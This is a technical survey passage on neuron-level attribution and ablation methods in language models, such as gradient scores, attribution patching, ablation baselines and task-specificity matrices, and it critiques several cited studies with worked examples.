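Integrated gradients with 20 steps in each of Llama-2-7b's 32 layers takes 640 forward and backward passes per prompt, compared with one for the gradient score. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* rejects integrated gradients for this reason and instead uses a single product of activation and gradient on its models, which have roughly 4 to 20 billion weights.

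### Neurons for nouns and verbs

Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, applied integrated gradients with ten steps to Llama-3-8B to find neurons tied to four grammatical categories: nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Their data were unfinished sentences from the British National Corpus. To make sure only one category could come next, they had another language model continue each sentence in ten ways, and kept the sentence only if the next word's category was the same in all ten continuations and the original.

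For each sentence, they took the top 5 per cent of neurons in every layer. For each category and layer, they then picked the 100 neurons that appeared most often in these lists. They used a chi-squared test to compare how often each neuron appeared for the four categories with how common the categories were in the data, and dropped neurons with a p-value above 0.05.

This test makes the comparison that Leng and Xiong's selection rule lacks. A neuron that scores high whatever the next word is will usually fail it. But passing shows only that a neuron's appearances are uneven, and with enough sentences even a slight preference is statistically significant. At a threshold of 0.05, about one in twenty neurons with no preference would pass by chance.

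Saki Norouzi and colleagues score the up value of each gated neuron, because an earlier study found it more promising than the gate value. With a baseline of zero, this choice should make no difference. If g is the gate value after Swish and u is the up value, the activation is a = gu, and the chain rule gives

u · ∂L/∂u = ug · ∂L/∂a = a · ∂L/∂a

The same holds for g and for every step of the integration. The scores can differ only if the gate value comes from before Swish or the baseline is not zero. It is uncertain whether Leng and Xiong scored the gate output or the full product, but the identity means they would have obtained the same number either way.

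### Attribution patching

Attribution patching uses pairs of prompts with different correct answers. The score of a neuron is

score = (a − a′) · ∂M/∂a

where a is its activation on the original prompt, a′ its activation on the alternative prompt, and M the metric, such as the difference between the logits of the two answers. The score estimates the effect of activation patching, which means running the model on one prompt while giving the neuron the value it had on the other.

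Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) report in *AtP* that attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt pair to score all neurons. Actual patching takes a separate forward pass for each neuron at each token, which comes to 2.7 billion passes for a 1,024-token prompt on the 70-billion-weight model Chinchilla.

Han and colleagues, who use attribution patching in their 46-task study, explain it with subject–verb agreement. The original prompt is "The keys on the table", which "are" should follow, and the alternative is "The key on the table", which "is" should follow. A neuron needs two properties to score high. Its activation must differ between the prompts, and the model's preference for "are" over "is" must depend on it. Three invented neurons show how this works:

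| Neuron | Activation, "keys" | Activation, "key" | Gradient of M | Patching score | Score with baseline zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to plurals and affects the verb | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Responds to plurals but does not affect the verb | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Helps the model find the subject | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 0 | 3.6 |

The neuron that helps the model find the subject is equally active on both prompts. Its patching score is the gradient multiplied by the difference in activation, so the score is zero however large the gradient is, even though removing the neuron would do the most damage.

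The same property is the method's main advantage. The neuron for English from the first section would be equally active on two English prompts, so it would no longer appear at the top of every list. Attribution patching therefore removes many general neurons without a separate comparison between tasks, but it cannot distinguish general neurons from neurons that the task needs on both prompts.

The selected neurons depend on how the two prompts in a pair differ. With 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, neurons that represent the 86 or the plus sign will mostly cancel out, and neurons that represent the last digit will remain. In three of the four logic tasks of Han and colleagues, the premises stay the same and only the question changes, from "Which is right?" to "Which is wrong?". A neuron that represents the valid conclusion could have the same activation in both cases and score zero, while neurons that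 respond to the word "wrong" could score high. So the selected neurons may have more to do with choosing between the offered answers than with drawing the inference.

Han and colleagues score the full activation at the last token of the prompt. In the example the last token is "table", so a neuron that is active only at "keys" receives no score. They require both prompts in a pair to have the same number of tokens, use only pairs where the model answers both prompts correctly, and add up the signed scores over all pairs.

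Their metric also avoids some of the curvature. If M is the margin s instead of the loss, its slope is 1 everywhere, and neurons A and B score exactly 4 and 1 however confident the model is. Kramár and colleagues note that a difference in logits may favour attribution patching because it is linear in the final logits. They also warn that the difference depends on which wrong answer the researcher chooses for comparison, and that several continuations may be plausible.

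### Failures and repairs

Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching against activation patching on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion weights. Attribution patching was the most efficient method they tried, but it missed some important components.

One problem with attribution patching is saturation. If an attention head already gives nearly all its weight to one token, a small change has almost no effect, but a large one may move the attention elsewhere. The fix is to recompute the attention weights with the patched values and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes, but it corrects the scores of the attention inputs, not those of neurons.

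The other problem is cancellation, which does affect neurons. Suppose a neuron raises the metric by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, and the neuron drops far down the ranking. The proposed remedy is to repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute scores. In the largest Pythia model, on a pair of prompts about Barcelona and Beijing, this recovered the most important neurons that the plain method had missed. The benefit was smaller over many pairs, because cancellation tends to depend on the particular pair. Studies that combine hundreds of pairs per task therefore probably benefit less from this remedy.

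*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) combines attribution patching with integrated gradients in a method called EAP-IG. It scores the connections between components, but the same approach can score neurons by running the model on several blends of the two inputs, averaging the gradients and multiplying by the difference in activation. This helps when the gradient on the original prompt is exactly zero, as happens when the metric is the divergence from the model's unpatched output, which is at its minimum before any patching. Because each blend changes all components at once, the method needs only slightly more compute than ordinary attribution patching, but the score is no longer the exact effect of changing one component alone.

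A method's name does not always indicate its baseline value. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) uses EAP-IG to edit facts in language models, on the grounds that plain gradients miss saturated neurons. Its formula for the plain version multiplies the gradient by the activation rather than by the difference between two activations, so that version is the ordinary gradient score.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured where the error comes from. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting the scores with the activation function's curvature alone gave errors above 750 per cent, worse than no correction. Leng and Xiong ignored the remainder on the grounds that the activation function has almost no curvature, and these results are evidence against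 that reasoning.

Zhang and Wang add the second-order term for the whole network instead, in several steps along the path if necessary. They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. When GPT-2 had to complete a sentence with the right name, five steps reduced this error from 18.1 to 3.0 per cent. Integrated gradients reached 3.3 per cent with the same amount of compute. On factual questions in Llama-3.1-8B, the error fell only from 53.2 to 48.7 per cent, and on the name task in Pythia-410M, a single correction step more than doubled the error. They estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task for the attention heads of a model with 8 billion weights, taken one at a time. Such a model has a few hundred times as many neurons as heads.

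Most of these errors concern attention heads. For neurons measured after their activation function, as is usual in this literature, the second-order term reduced the error by only 2 to 7 per cent. Zhang and Wang explain this by the nearly linear effect of such neurons on the output. This fits the example of the forty small neurons, since a single neuron usually changes the output so little that the tangent is accurate. In neuron studies, curvature is therefore mainly a problem when many neurons change at once.

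They also mention relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with different rules for passing importance back through the network, and say it finds better circuits. They left it out of their comparison because it scores components at a different level of detail.

### Neurons that help and neurons that hinder

If P is the probability of the correct answer, the signed score a · ∂P/∂a is positive for a neuron whose removal would lower P and negative for one whose removal would raise it. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* averages this score over its examples and selects the neurons with the highest averages. Han and colleagues also keep only positive scores. Both methods therefore leave out neurons that hinder the task, while Leng and Xiong's method includes them because it uses the absolute value.

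*Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* uses both ends of the ranking. Its method, NeuronLLM, works on multiple-choice questions with four options:

1. Turn each question into three versions with the options in different orders.
2. Compute integrated gradients from zero in 16 steps, using the probability of the correct letter relative to the other three, and add up the signed scores over the three versions.
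3. For each of five example questions, mark the 5,000 highest neurons as good and the 5,000 lowest as bad. Discard neurons that are good for one question and bad for another.
4. Add up the remaining scores and take the 100 highest and the 100 lowest neurons.

The shuffling is meant to correct for lucky answers. A neuron that favours the letter B raises the probability of the correct answer when B is correct and lowers it when B is wrong, so its scores tend to cancel. The evaluation also counts a question as understood only if the model answers at least two of the three versions correctly. A model that always chooses B would fail any question whose correct option is in a different position in each version. Random guessing still passes 16 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for a single question.

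As described in the previous section, signed sums approach zero for every neuron in a model fully trained on a task's data. Integration avoids this because the integral includes the remainder. As with BERT, the formula changes one neuron at a time, so five questions, each in three versions, would take about 85 million passes for Llama-2-7b, compared with 7,680 if whole layers were scaled.

The tests covered named entities, phrase structure, sentiment and common-sense questions. To lower performance, the researchers set good neurons to zero and doubled bad ones; to raise it, they did the reverse. They changed 100 neurons in total. The table shows the relative change in accuracy, averaged over the four tasks:

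| Model | Drop, good neurons only | Drop, bad neurons only | Drop, both | Gain, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 42.1% | 44.6% | 51.4% | 16.7% |
| Baichuan 2-7b | 46.0% | 28.9% | 54.2% | 22.8% |
| Llama-2-13b | 22.8% | 26.0% | 33.0% | 9.2% |

Random neurons changed the average by at most 0.7 per cent in the intended direction. On three tasks, Llama-2-7b's accuracy fell from between 43 and 60 per cent to about 28 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. On sentiment, it fell from 56 to about 19 per cent. One of the four options for that task was "Not sure", which is never correct, and this may be why the result is below chance.

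These effects are large for so few neurons. Leng and Xiong select about 350 times as many in the same model. The effects also show that the sign of the score is informative, because doubling the neurons with the lowest scores substantially harms performance.

The comparison with earlier methods is less convincing than the averages suggest. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* tries eleven mixtures of good and bad neurons for its own method, NeuronLLM, and reports the best one, while the earlier methods supply only good neurons. In a fairer comparison using good neurons alone, NeuronLLM still beats the strongest earlier method, with a drop of 42.1 against 34.6 per cent in Llama-2-7b and 46.0 against 23.7 per cent in Baichuan. But all of NeuronLLM's scores come from only five questions per task, so the choice of questions could matter a lot.

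### Zero, an average or another input

The baseline value determines what a high score means. Suppose that the neuron for English has an activation of 3.0 on a favourable tweet and that the gradient has a size of 0.1:

| Baseline value | Score | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.30 | The effect of the neuron contributing nothing |
| 1.0, its average over text in many languages | 0.20 | The effect of its being more active here than on text in general |
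| 2.9, its average over the task's own data | 0.01 | The effect of what distinguishes this tweet from the others |
| 3.0, its value on an unfavourable tweet | 0 | The effect of what distinguishes the two tweets |

A baseline of zero is useful for testing whether the model needs a neuron at all, so general neurons rank high. An average over the task's data, or a contrasting input, is better for studying how the model tells one case from another, because anything all the cases require drops out. These baselines don't directly measure how specific a neuron is to the task. An average over general text comes closest because it compares the task with other text, but the neuron for English still keeps two thirds of its score.

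Han and colleagues object to setting activations to zero because this can take them outside their normal range and damage the model for reasons unrelated to what the neurons do. The objection is fairly weak for a single gated neuron, whose activation can lie on either side of zero, but stronger for thousands of neurons, which would rarely all be at zero together.

A score can predict the result of deactivation only if both use the same baseline value. Leng and Xiong use zero for both, and Han and colleagues use the neuron's value on the alternative input for both. A researcher who selected neurons by attribution patching and then set them to zero would miss the neuron that helps the model find the subject, even though setting that neuron to zero does the most damage.

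## Deactivation: does the task need the selected neurons?

Leng and Xiong ran their deactivation experiment on Llama-2-7b and on Bloom-7b1, an open multilingual model of about the same size. They first fine-tuned each model on a mixture of tasks. Then, for each of their twelve datasets, they set the 10 per cent of neurons with the highest gradient scores to zero and tested the model on that dataset again, with a random control for comparison. The table gives the average accuracy on the six classification datasets and the average Rouge-L on the six generation datasets:

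| Model and type of task | Intact model | Selected neurons at zero | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b, classification | 87.7 | 76.0 | 84.8 |
| Llama-2-7b, generation | 45.6 | 32.0 | 42.3 |
| Bloom-7b1, classification | 85.7 | 76.2 | 83.9 |
| Bloom-7b1, generation | 43.5 | 30.3 | 41.1 |

Deactivating the selected neurons lowered scores more than the random control did on every dataset in both models. In Llama-2-7b, the drop ranged from 7.8 points on SST-2, a set of film reviews, to 21.4 on Paws, where the model decides whether two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same thing. The random control lowered scores by 1.2 to 4.3 points. In Bloom-7b1, the Paws score fell by only 8.7 points, and the largest drop was 19.1 points, on writing science questions.

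The gradient score therefore finds neurons that matter more than most. But the experiment does not show that the tasks require them, because Llama-2-7b still averaged 76.0 on classification after deactivation. On MNLI, where guessing among three labels would give about 33 per cent, it reached 73.3. Before any fine-tuning, the model averaged 53.3 on classification and 19.8 on generation, so deactivation removed about a third of the gain from fine-tuning in classification and about half in generation. It removed four fifths of the gain on E2E, a data-to-text task, but less than a quarter on MNLI.

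### What the random control leaves open

The gradient score multiplies a neuron's activation by its gradient, so the selected neurons tend to be very active, while many random neurons are not. *Training-Free Activation Sparsity* (2024) set the smallest 40 to 50 per cent of activations in Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models to zero with little loss of performance. But in *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models* (2026), Song, Yin and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B lost a lot of accuracy on common-sense questions when they deactivated even the least active 20 per cent of neurons. The two studies differ in which activations they set to zero and in how they measure the loss, so it is uncertain how much of a random set can be deactivated with little effect.

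Deactivation can make neurons look important to a task just because their activations are large, as *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) points out. Suppose that the selected neurons in a layer have activations of about 2.0 and random neurons about 0.2, and that their output vectors all have length 1 and point in unrelated directions. Setting 1,000 selected neurons to zero then moves the residual stream by about 2.0 × √1000, or 63, while setting 1,000 random neurons to zero moves it by about 6.3. The larger change could reduce task performance more even if the selected neurons had nothing to do with the task.

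Leng and Xiong matched the control neurons to the selected ones only in number. A better control would pair each selected neuron with an unselected one from the same layer that has a similar average activation size. Deactivating either set would then disturb the same layers by roughly the same amount, and the main remaining difference between the sets would be the gradient. If deactivating the matched neurons did as much damage as deactivating the selected ones, the gradient would have added nothing to a ranking by activation.

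Other studies have come closer to such a control, mostly for units other than neurons. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) removes 1,000 single weights. As a control, it sorts each matrix's weights into ten groups by size and draws as many random weights from each group as the targeted set has in that group. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) matches activation size directly. It studies features, which are directions that an auxiliary network finds in a model's activations, and compares those that respond to a single token with random features of similar activation size at the same positions. Removing the single-token features did more damage, so activation size did not explain the whole effect. The effect size was 0.56 to 0.70, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means more damage every time. The effect was much stronger where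 activations were large, at 0.69 to 0.83 among the most active quarter of features and 0.27 to 0.43 among the least active quarter.

In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026), removing a small group of "keystone" neurons made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct collapse. Among the controls, removing random neurons from the same layers and modules caused only limited damage, and removing neurons with large weights lowered performance without causing the same collapse.

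The gap between selected and random neurons can be much smaller. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* suppressed nine selected neurons in Gemma 3 4B, and accuracy on trivia questions fell from 49.6 to 47.2 per cent, a drop of 2.4 points. Suppressing random neurons from the same layers lowered it by 1.4 points, to 48.2 per cent. The paper reports a significant effect, but its significance test compares suppression with the intact model, not with random neurons. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) selected the top 1 per cent of units for each of many grammatical phenomena. Fixing those units at an average value lowered accuracy by 7.88 per cent, compared with 5.82 per cent for random units.

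Comparison with a single random set can also mislead. *Calibrated concept profiles* compared the neurons chosen for each of 16 concepts with 320 random sets of the same size. By the end of training, deactivating the chosen neurons did more damage than deactivating any of the random sets for only 8 of the 16 concepts. A few random sets did a lot of damage because they included neurons that the whole model relies on. If a model had five such neurons, a random tenth of all its neurons would include at least one 41 per cent of the time. Leng and Xiong give one figure for random deactivation per dataset and don't report how much it varies between draws.

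### Is zero the right baseline value?

Suppose a neuron adds 3 to the model's score for "positive" relative to "negative" on every film review. The rest of the model contributes −1 on favourable reviews and −5 on unfavourable ones, so the totals are 2 and −2, and every answer is correct. Setting the neuron to zero changes the totals to −1 and −5, and the model always answers "negative". If half the reviews are favourable, accuracy falls from 100 to 50 per cent, even though the neuron carried no information about the review. Fixing the neuron at its average value instead would have left accuracy at 100 per cent.

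*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* calls zero an arbitrary value because it isn't inherently neutral for the model. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), which reduces a model to the components a task needs, found that setting components to zero was more disruptive than setting them to an average, so it had to keep more components to preserve performance.

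Instead of zero, a neuron can be set to its average value (mean ablation), its value on another input (resample ablation), or the constant that keeps the loss lowest (optimal ablation). *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes the third method. Any of these replacements removes the neuron's information about the current input, but a badly chosen value also passes false information to later layers. The paper calls this "spoofing" and attributes all damage beyond that of optimal ablation to spoofing.

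Now take a neuron that adds 2 to the preference for "positive" on favourable reviews and subtracts 2 on unfavourable ones, while the rest of the model is undecided. With the loss ln(1 + e^(−s)) from the earlier examples, the results are:

| Value given to the neuron | Average loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Its actual value | 0.127 | 100% |
| Zero, which is also its average and the optimal constant | 0.693 | 50% |
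| Its value on a randomly chosen review | 1.127 | 50% |
| Its value on a review of the opposite kind | 2.127 | 0% |

Zero is the best replacement value for this neuron. The values from other reviews do extra damage because they sometimes, or always, point to the wrong answer.

Han and colleagues found the same ordering in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Accuracy on language tasks fell by 19.6 points when they gave the neurons selected for those tasks their values from the alternative prompt, and by 8.5 points when they set the neurons to zero. They had expected this, because a value from the alternative prompt pushes the model towards the wrong answer. The size of their main results is therefore not comparable with Leng and Xiong's.

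Replacing activations with zero or with their average often gives similar results. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on mathematical word problems by 40.6 points with zero and 36.3 with the average, a difference within the variation between samples. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, the drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or more in five model families, but only at 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. The five families had average activations very close to zero, but the paper describes this average as covering all units in all layers together, so it could be close to zero even if many individual units have averages far from it. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) used zero because its results varied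 more with averages.

### Removing many neurons together

Suppose two neurons each contribute 4 to the margin s, so s = 8. Removing either one leaves s = 4 and raises the loss by 0.018. Removing both leaves s = 0 and raises the loss by 0.693. The joint effect is about 19 times the sum of the two separate effects, because either neuron alone is enough for the correct prediction.

The sum can also be too high. If the first neuron affects the answer only by activating the second, removing either one breaks the same chain. Each removal might raise the loss by 0.3, and removing both would still raise it by 0.3.

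Highly ranked neurons may therefore include many from the same chain, while neurons that can substitute for one another may rank low and stay active. Both possibilities would help explain why Llama-2-7b kept most of its accuracy.

Song, Yin and colleagues studied this dependence because they deactivate the neurons with the *lowest* scores to make models faster. Deactivating neurons changes the gradients of others in the same layer, and the activations and gradients in later layers. The appendix to *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models* reports that in Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion weights, about 94 to 95 per cent of neurons' scores fell after other neurons were deactivated. The dependence was stronger in models that run attention and the feed-forward layer one after the other, as Llama models do, than in Phi-2, which runs them in parallel.

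To correct for this without recomputing every score, Song, Yin and colleagues keep the sign of the activation times the gradient and add

½ · |a| · √(Σ g_k²)

where a is the neuron's activation and the sum covers the gradients g_k of all neurons in its layer. The square root is the same for every neuron in a layer, so within a layer the correction simply favours the more active neurons. The improvement was large. Answering questions from a benchmark called TruthfulQA, the intact Llama-3-8B had a BLEU score of 26.5. With 60 per cent of units deactivated, it kept 21.7 with the corrected score but only 3.6 with the uncorrected one.

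A smaller deactivation in the same experiment casts more doubt on Leng and Xiong's method. Song, Yin and colleagues ranked units by the *absolute* value of activation times gradient, as Leng and Xiong do, and deactivated the lowest 10 per cent. BLEU fell by almost a third, from 26.5 to 18.4, although these should have been the least important units in the model. In Leng and Xiong's generation tasks, deactivating a random 10 per cent lowered Rouge-L by only about 7 per cent.

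The comparison is loose, because the deactivated units included attention heads and the choice of units changed with every token. BLEU also penalises harmless changes in wording. The BLEU score of one answer about eating watermelon seeds fell from 6.73 to 1.70 after 10 per cent of units were deactivated, although the answer was still fluent and correct. Rouge-L has the same weakness, so part of the drop in scores on Leng and Xiong's generation tasks may reflect different wording rather than lost ability.

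### Compensation by later layers

Later layers can also hide part of the damage. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, switched off single attention layers in a language model and found that another layer compensated, and that late feed-forward layers lower the probability of whichever token is currently most likely. These results surprised them because the model had been trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and so teaches a network to work without them. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) extended the work to single attention heads and found this "self-repair" in later layers of several models, but it was noisy and incomplete, and its strength varied between heads.

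Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a simple explanation. Suppose that one neuron adds 4 to the margin and a later neuron responds to the first one's output by subtracting 1. Together they add 3. Removing the first neuron also removes the later one's −1, so the margin falls by 3 instead of 4. This makes the later neuron seem to have offset a quarter of the damage, although it still responds to its input in the same way as before.

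They tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, which had to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the right answer. They moved the core neurons' activations in steps from their value on a true statement to their value on the matching false one, or the reverse, and measured the contributions of later components at each step. For 68 of 81 components, the contribution rose or fell reliably with how far the activations had moved, and 52 of these opposed the core neurons. Straight lines fitted to three steps predicted the contributions at two others with a median error of 9 per cent of each component's range. An emergency mechanism would more likely leave the contributions unchanged until the damage passed some threshold.

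This is good evidence for the explanation, but only for one task at one answer position. The components were chosen because their output vectors raise or lower the scores of words such as "true" and "false". The lines also hold only within the normal range of activations.

Zero can fall well outside that range. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 5 on true statements and 3 on false ones, so that the information is in how far the activation is from the midpoint, 4, and in which direction. Setting the neuron to zero puts it four times as far from the midpoint as its value for "false", and on the same side. On a true statement, this replaces the neuron's signal for "true" with an exaggerated signal for "false", rather than removing the signal. If the two activations had been 1 and −1, zero would have been the midpoint, and setting the neuron to zero would have removed the information.

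Deactivated neurons look less necessary than their contribution would suggest when the rest of the model compensates for them. Setting neurons to zero can also make them look more necessary than they are, if zero is far from their usual activation. Leng and Xiong's averages could contain both errors, and their experiment does not separate them.

### Seven tasks and seven newer models

*Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* reports far larger effects from deactivating far fewer neurons. It covers seven open models and seven tasks: three sets of multiple-choice questions on Chinese, US and Swiss law, plus mathematics, medicine, physical common sense and translation. For each task, it selects the top 0.5 per cent of neurons on a training split, sets them to zero and measures performance on a separate test split. The separate split is important because neurons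 selected and tested on the same questions could reflect peculiarities of those questions. Leng and Xiong say only that the data used for their scores is task-specific.

The table shows the two models with the clearest and least clear results. The figures are accuracy, except for translation, where they are F1 scores comparing the output with a reference translation.

| Task | Qwen3-14B, intact | Selected at zero | Random control | GPT-OSS-20B, intact | Selected at zero | Random control |
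|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese law | 68.4 | 0.1 | 66.5 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 18.3 |
| US law | 70.8 | 0.2 | 71.0 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 46.6 |
| Swiss law | 24.0 | 4.6 | 31.6 | 20.8 | 0.0 | 13.0 |
| Mathematics | 86.4 | 0.2 | 84.7 | 62.1 | 0.2 | 75.3 |
| Medicine | 79.4 | 0.5 | 76.9 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 23.0 |
| Physical common sense | 87.5 | 0.8 | 84.1 | 11.2 | 23.1 | 38.9 |
| Translation | 90.2 | 0.0 | 89.3 | 43.3 | 12.7 | 41.7 |

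After the selected neurons were deactivated, performance fell below 5 per cent in 45 of the 49 combinations of model and task, across all seven models. In Qwen3-14B, deactivating randomly chosen neurons instead left performance almost unchanged.

But the drop in accuracy is too large for a loss of knowledge to explain. The common-sense task, PIQA, has two options per question, so a model with no knowledge of physics would still be right about half the time. An accuracy of 0.8 per cent suggests that the model no longer gave usable answers. Deactivation may have left it unable to follow the answer format or write coherent text. If so, the task needs these neurons only in the way that any task with a written answer would.

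Some of the intact models also score far below chance, which points to the same problem with answer formats. GPT-OSS-20B gets 11.2 per cent on PIQA, and deactivating its selected neurons doubles that score. The random control changes the result by more than 10 points in 20 of the 49 combinations, although the paper says it leaves performance almost identical to the baseline. In 13 of those 20, the result improves. Deactivating random neurons is unlikely to add knowledge of medicine or law, so it probably changes how often the model gives its answer in the expected format.

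The study also counts some outputs of the attention blocks as neurons, including queries and keys, which determine which earlier tokens each token draws on. Many of the selected neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-OSS-20B are attention outputs. The random control contains fewer of them because it draws uniformly from all neurons, without matching for component, layer or activation. Part of the difference between deactivating selected and random neurons may therefore come from disrupting attention.

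The number of neurons that must be deactivated before accuracy falls varies between models. In Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy starts to fall between the top 10 and the top 100. In the two Qwen models, it falls sharply between 100 and 1,000. Redundancy among the neurons could explain such a threshold, but accuracy can also show one without redundancy, because an answer changes only once its margin over the alternatives drops below zero.

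It is still surprising that deactivating 0.5 per cent of units can reduce performance to almost nothing when deactivating 10 per cent of neurons took only 11.7 points off Leng and Xiong's classification average. Leng and Xiong's absolute scores, unlike the legal study's signed scores, also select neurons that hinder the task, and deactivating those may offset some of the loss. Their models had also been fine-tuned on the kind of task they were tested on, which may have made the short label answers harder to disrupt. Applying both scores to the same model, deactivating equal numbers of feed-forward neurons and counting unusable answers would show which of these differences matters.

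## Specificity: does deactivation spare other tasks?

To test whether neurons are specific to a task, researchers select a set of neurons for each of several tasks. They then deactivate one set at a time and measure the model's performance on every task. The results form a matrix with a row for each deactivated set and a column for each task, so the diagonal contains the effect of each set on its own task. Researchers can read across a row to compare the damage one set does to different tasks, or down a column to compare the damage different sets do to one task.

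### Why one drop is not enough

Suppose that deactivating a model's sentiment neurons lowers accuracy on sentiment by 40 points and on arithmetic by 5. What this means depends on the effect of the arithmetic neurons:

| Deactivated neurons | Drop on sentiment | Drop on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment neurons | 40 | 5 |
| Arithmetic neurons, if sentiment is just a fragile task | 32 | 4 |
| Arithmetic neurons, if each task has neurons of its own | 5 | 40 |

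If sentiment is simply a fragile task, the sentiment row and column can make the sentiment neurons look specific to it when they are not. Deactivating these neurons damages sentiment more than any other task, and no other set damages sentiment as much. But deactivating the arithmetic neurons also damages sentiment eight times as much as arithmetic, so there is no evidence that either set is specific to its own task.

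If the arithmetic neurons mainly damage arithmetic, the result is a double dissociation: each set does more harm to its own task than to the other. Let D(A, B) be the drop on task B after deactivating A's neurons, and suppose that it depends only on how disruptive the set is and how fragile the task is:

D(A, B) = p_A · f_B

Then D(A, A) can exceed D(A, B) only if f_A is greater than f_B, and D(B, B) can exceed D(B, A) only if f_B is greater than f_A. f_A and f_B cannot satisfy both conditions, and the same holds if p and f are added instead of multiplied. Unlike a single drop, a double dissociation therefore rules out the explanation that some tasks are simply more fragile and some sets more disruptive.

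The reasoning comes from neuropsychology. Han and colleagues compare their experiment to brain damage in the left-hemisphere language regions. Such damage can severely impair language while leaving formal reasoning intact. A patient with impaired formal reasoning but intact language would complete the double dissociation.

Two tasks can pass this test even if they rely on mostly the same neurons. If deactivating each task's set lowered the score on that task by 40 points and on the other by 35, they would still pass. So the size of the off-diagonal drops matters as much as whether they are smaller than the diagonal ones.

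### A diagonal where there should be blocks

Leng and Xiong report two matrices for Llama-2-7b, one for their six classification datasets and one for their six generation datasets. They give the values only in a figure, but write that the effects on the diagonal are "significantly higher" than the others in the same row and column. They do not mention a statistical test. If this pattern holds throughout, all fifteen pairs of datasets in each matrix show a double dissociation.

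The main deactivation results limit the other values, assuming that both come from the same runs. Deactivating the neurons selected for SST-2, the film reviews, lowered accuracy on SST-2 by 7.8 points, so it must have lowered accuracy on each of the other five classification datasets by less than that. Deactivating random neurons lowered accuracy on those five by between 1.2 and 4.3 points. The limits are much looser for the Paws neurons, because deactivating them lowered accuracy on Paws by 21.4 points. Doing so could also have lowered accuracy on GPTNLI, one of the two datasets on inference between sentences, by almost 11 points without contradicting the description, because deactivating GPTNLI's own neurons lowered it by 11.0.

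The twelve datasets form six pairs, each covering one kind of task. For example, AmazonFood and SST-2 are both sentiment classification, and QQP and Paws are both paraphrase detection. If the neurons were specific to the *task*, deactivating AmazonFood's neurons should hurt performance on SST-2 about as much as on AmazonFood, and the matrix would show two-by-two blocks along the diagonal. But Leng and Xiong report that the diagonal stands out even against the partner dataset, which suggests that much of what they found is specific to the *dataset*.

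The neurons may also be somewhat specific to the task. Leng and Xiong don't say whether each dataset's partner suffered the second-largest drop. Partner datasets also differ in difficulty as well as wording. Paws, for example, is a harder test of paraphrase than most because its sentences are nearly identical. But an isolated diagonal doesn't support Leng and Xiong's conclusion that the matrices "ensure the task-specificity" of the neurons.

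The matrices also keep classification and generation apart, so they say nothing about whether a summarisation dataset's neurons matter for sentiment.

### Eight tasks, scored at the separators

Song and colleagues published their whole matrix for eight tasks in the chat version of Llama-2-7b. Their score differs from the gradient score in ways that affect how to interpret their results.

The paper defines the loss as the negative log-probability of the special tokens that separate the parts of a prompt. Its method sums the gradient of this loss over those tokens, reduces it to one number per neuron and selects the 5 per cent of neurons with the largest values in the whole model.

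Unlike the gradient score, this does not multiply the gradient by the activation. Let z be a neuron's gate value before Swish, u its up value and a = Swish(z) · u its activation. The chain rule gives

∂L/∂z = Swish′(z) · u · ∂L/∂a

When the Swish input z is 0, the activation is also 0, but Swish′(0) is ½, so the gradient can still be large. Deactivating the neuron at that token would change nothing, yet it can rank near the top. The score measures how strongly training would change the neuron's gate weights, not the effect of removing the neuron.

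The loss also excludes the answers. They appear in the prompt after each worked example, but the loss only measures how well the model predicts the separators around them. A neuron could therefore score high because it helps the model predict where an example ends, which all eight tasks require.

To deactivate neurons, Song and colleagues multiplied their activations by 0 or 0.05, using whichever value worked better for each task. They compared their method with random neurons and with several other ways of selecting neurons, including one that takes the largest gradients over all tokens:

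| Deactivated neurons | Accuracy on the target task | Average accuracy on the other seven | Target drop minus other drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8 | 56.8 | – |
| Random | 55.3 | 54.2 | −1.1 |
| Largest gradients, all tokens | 36.1 | 39.8 | 3.7 |
| Largest gradients, special tokens | 13.8 | 26.8 | 13.0 |

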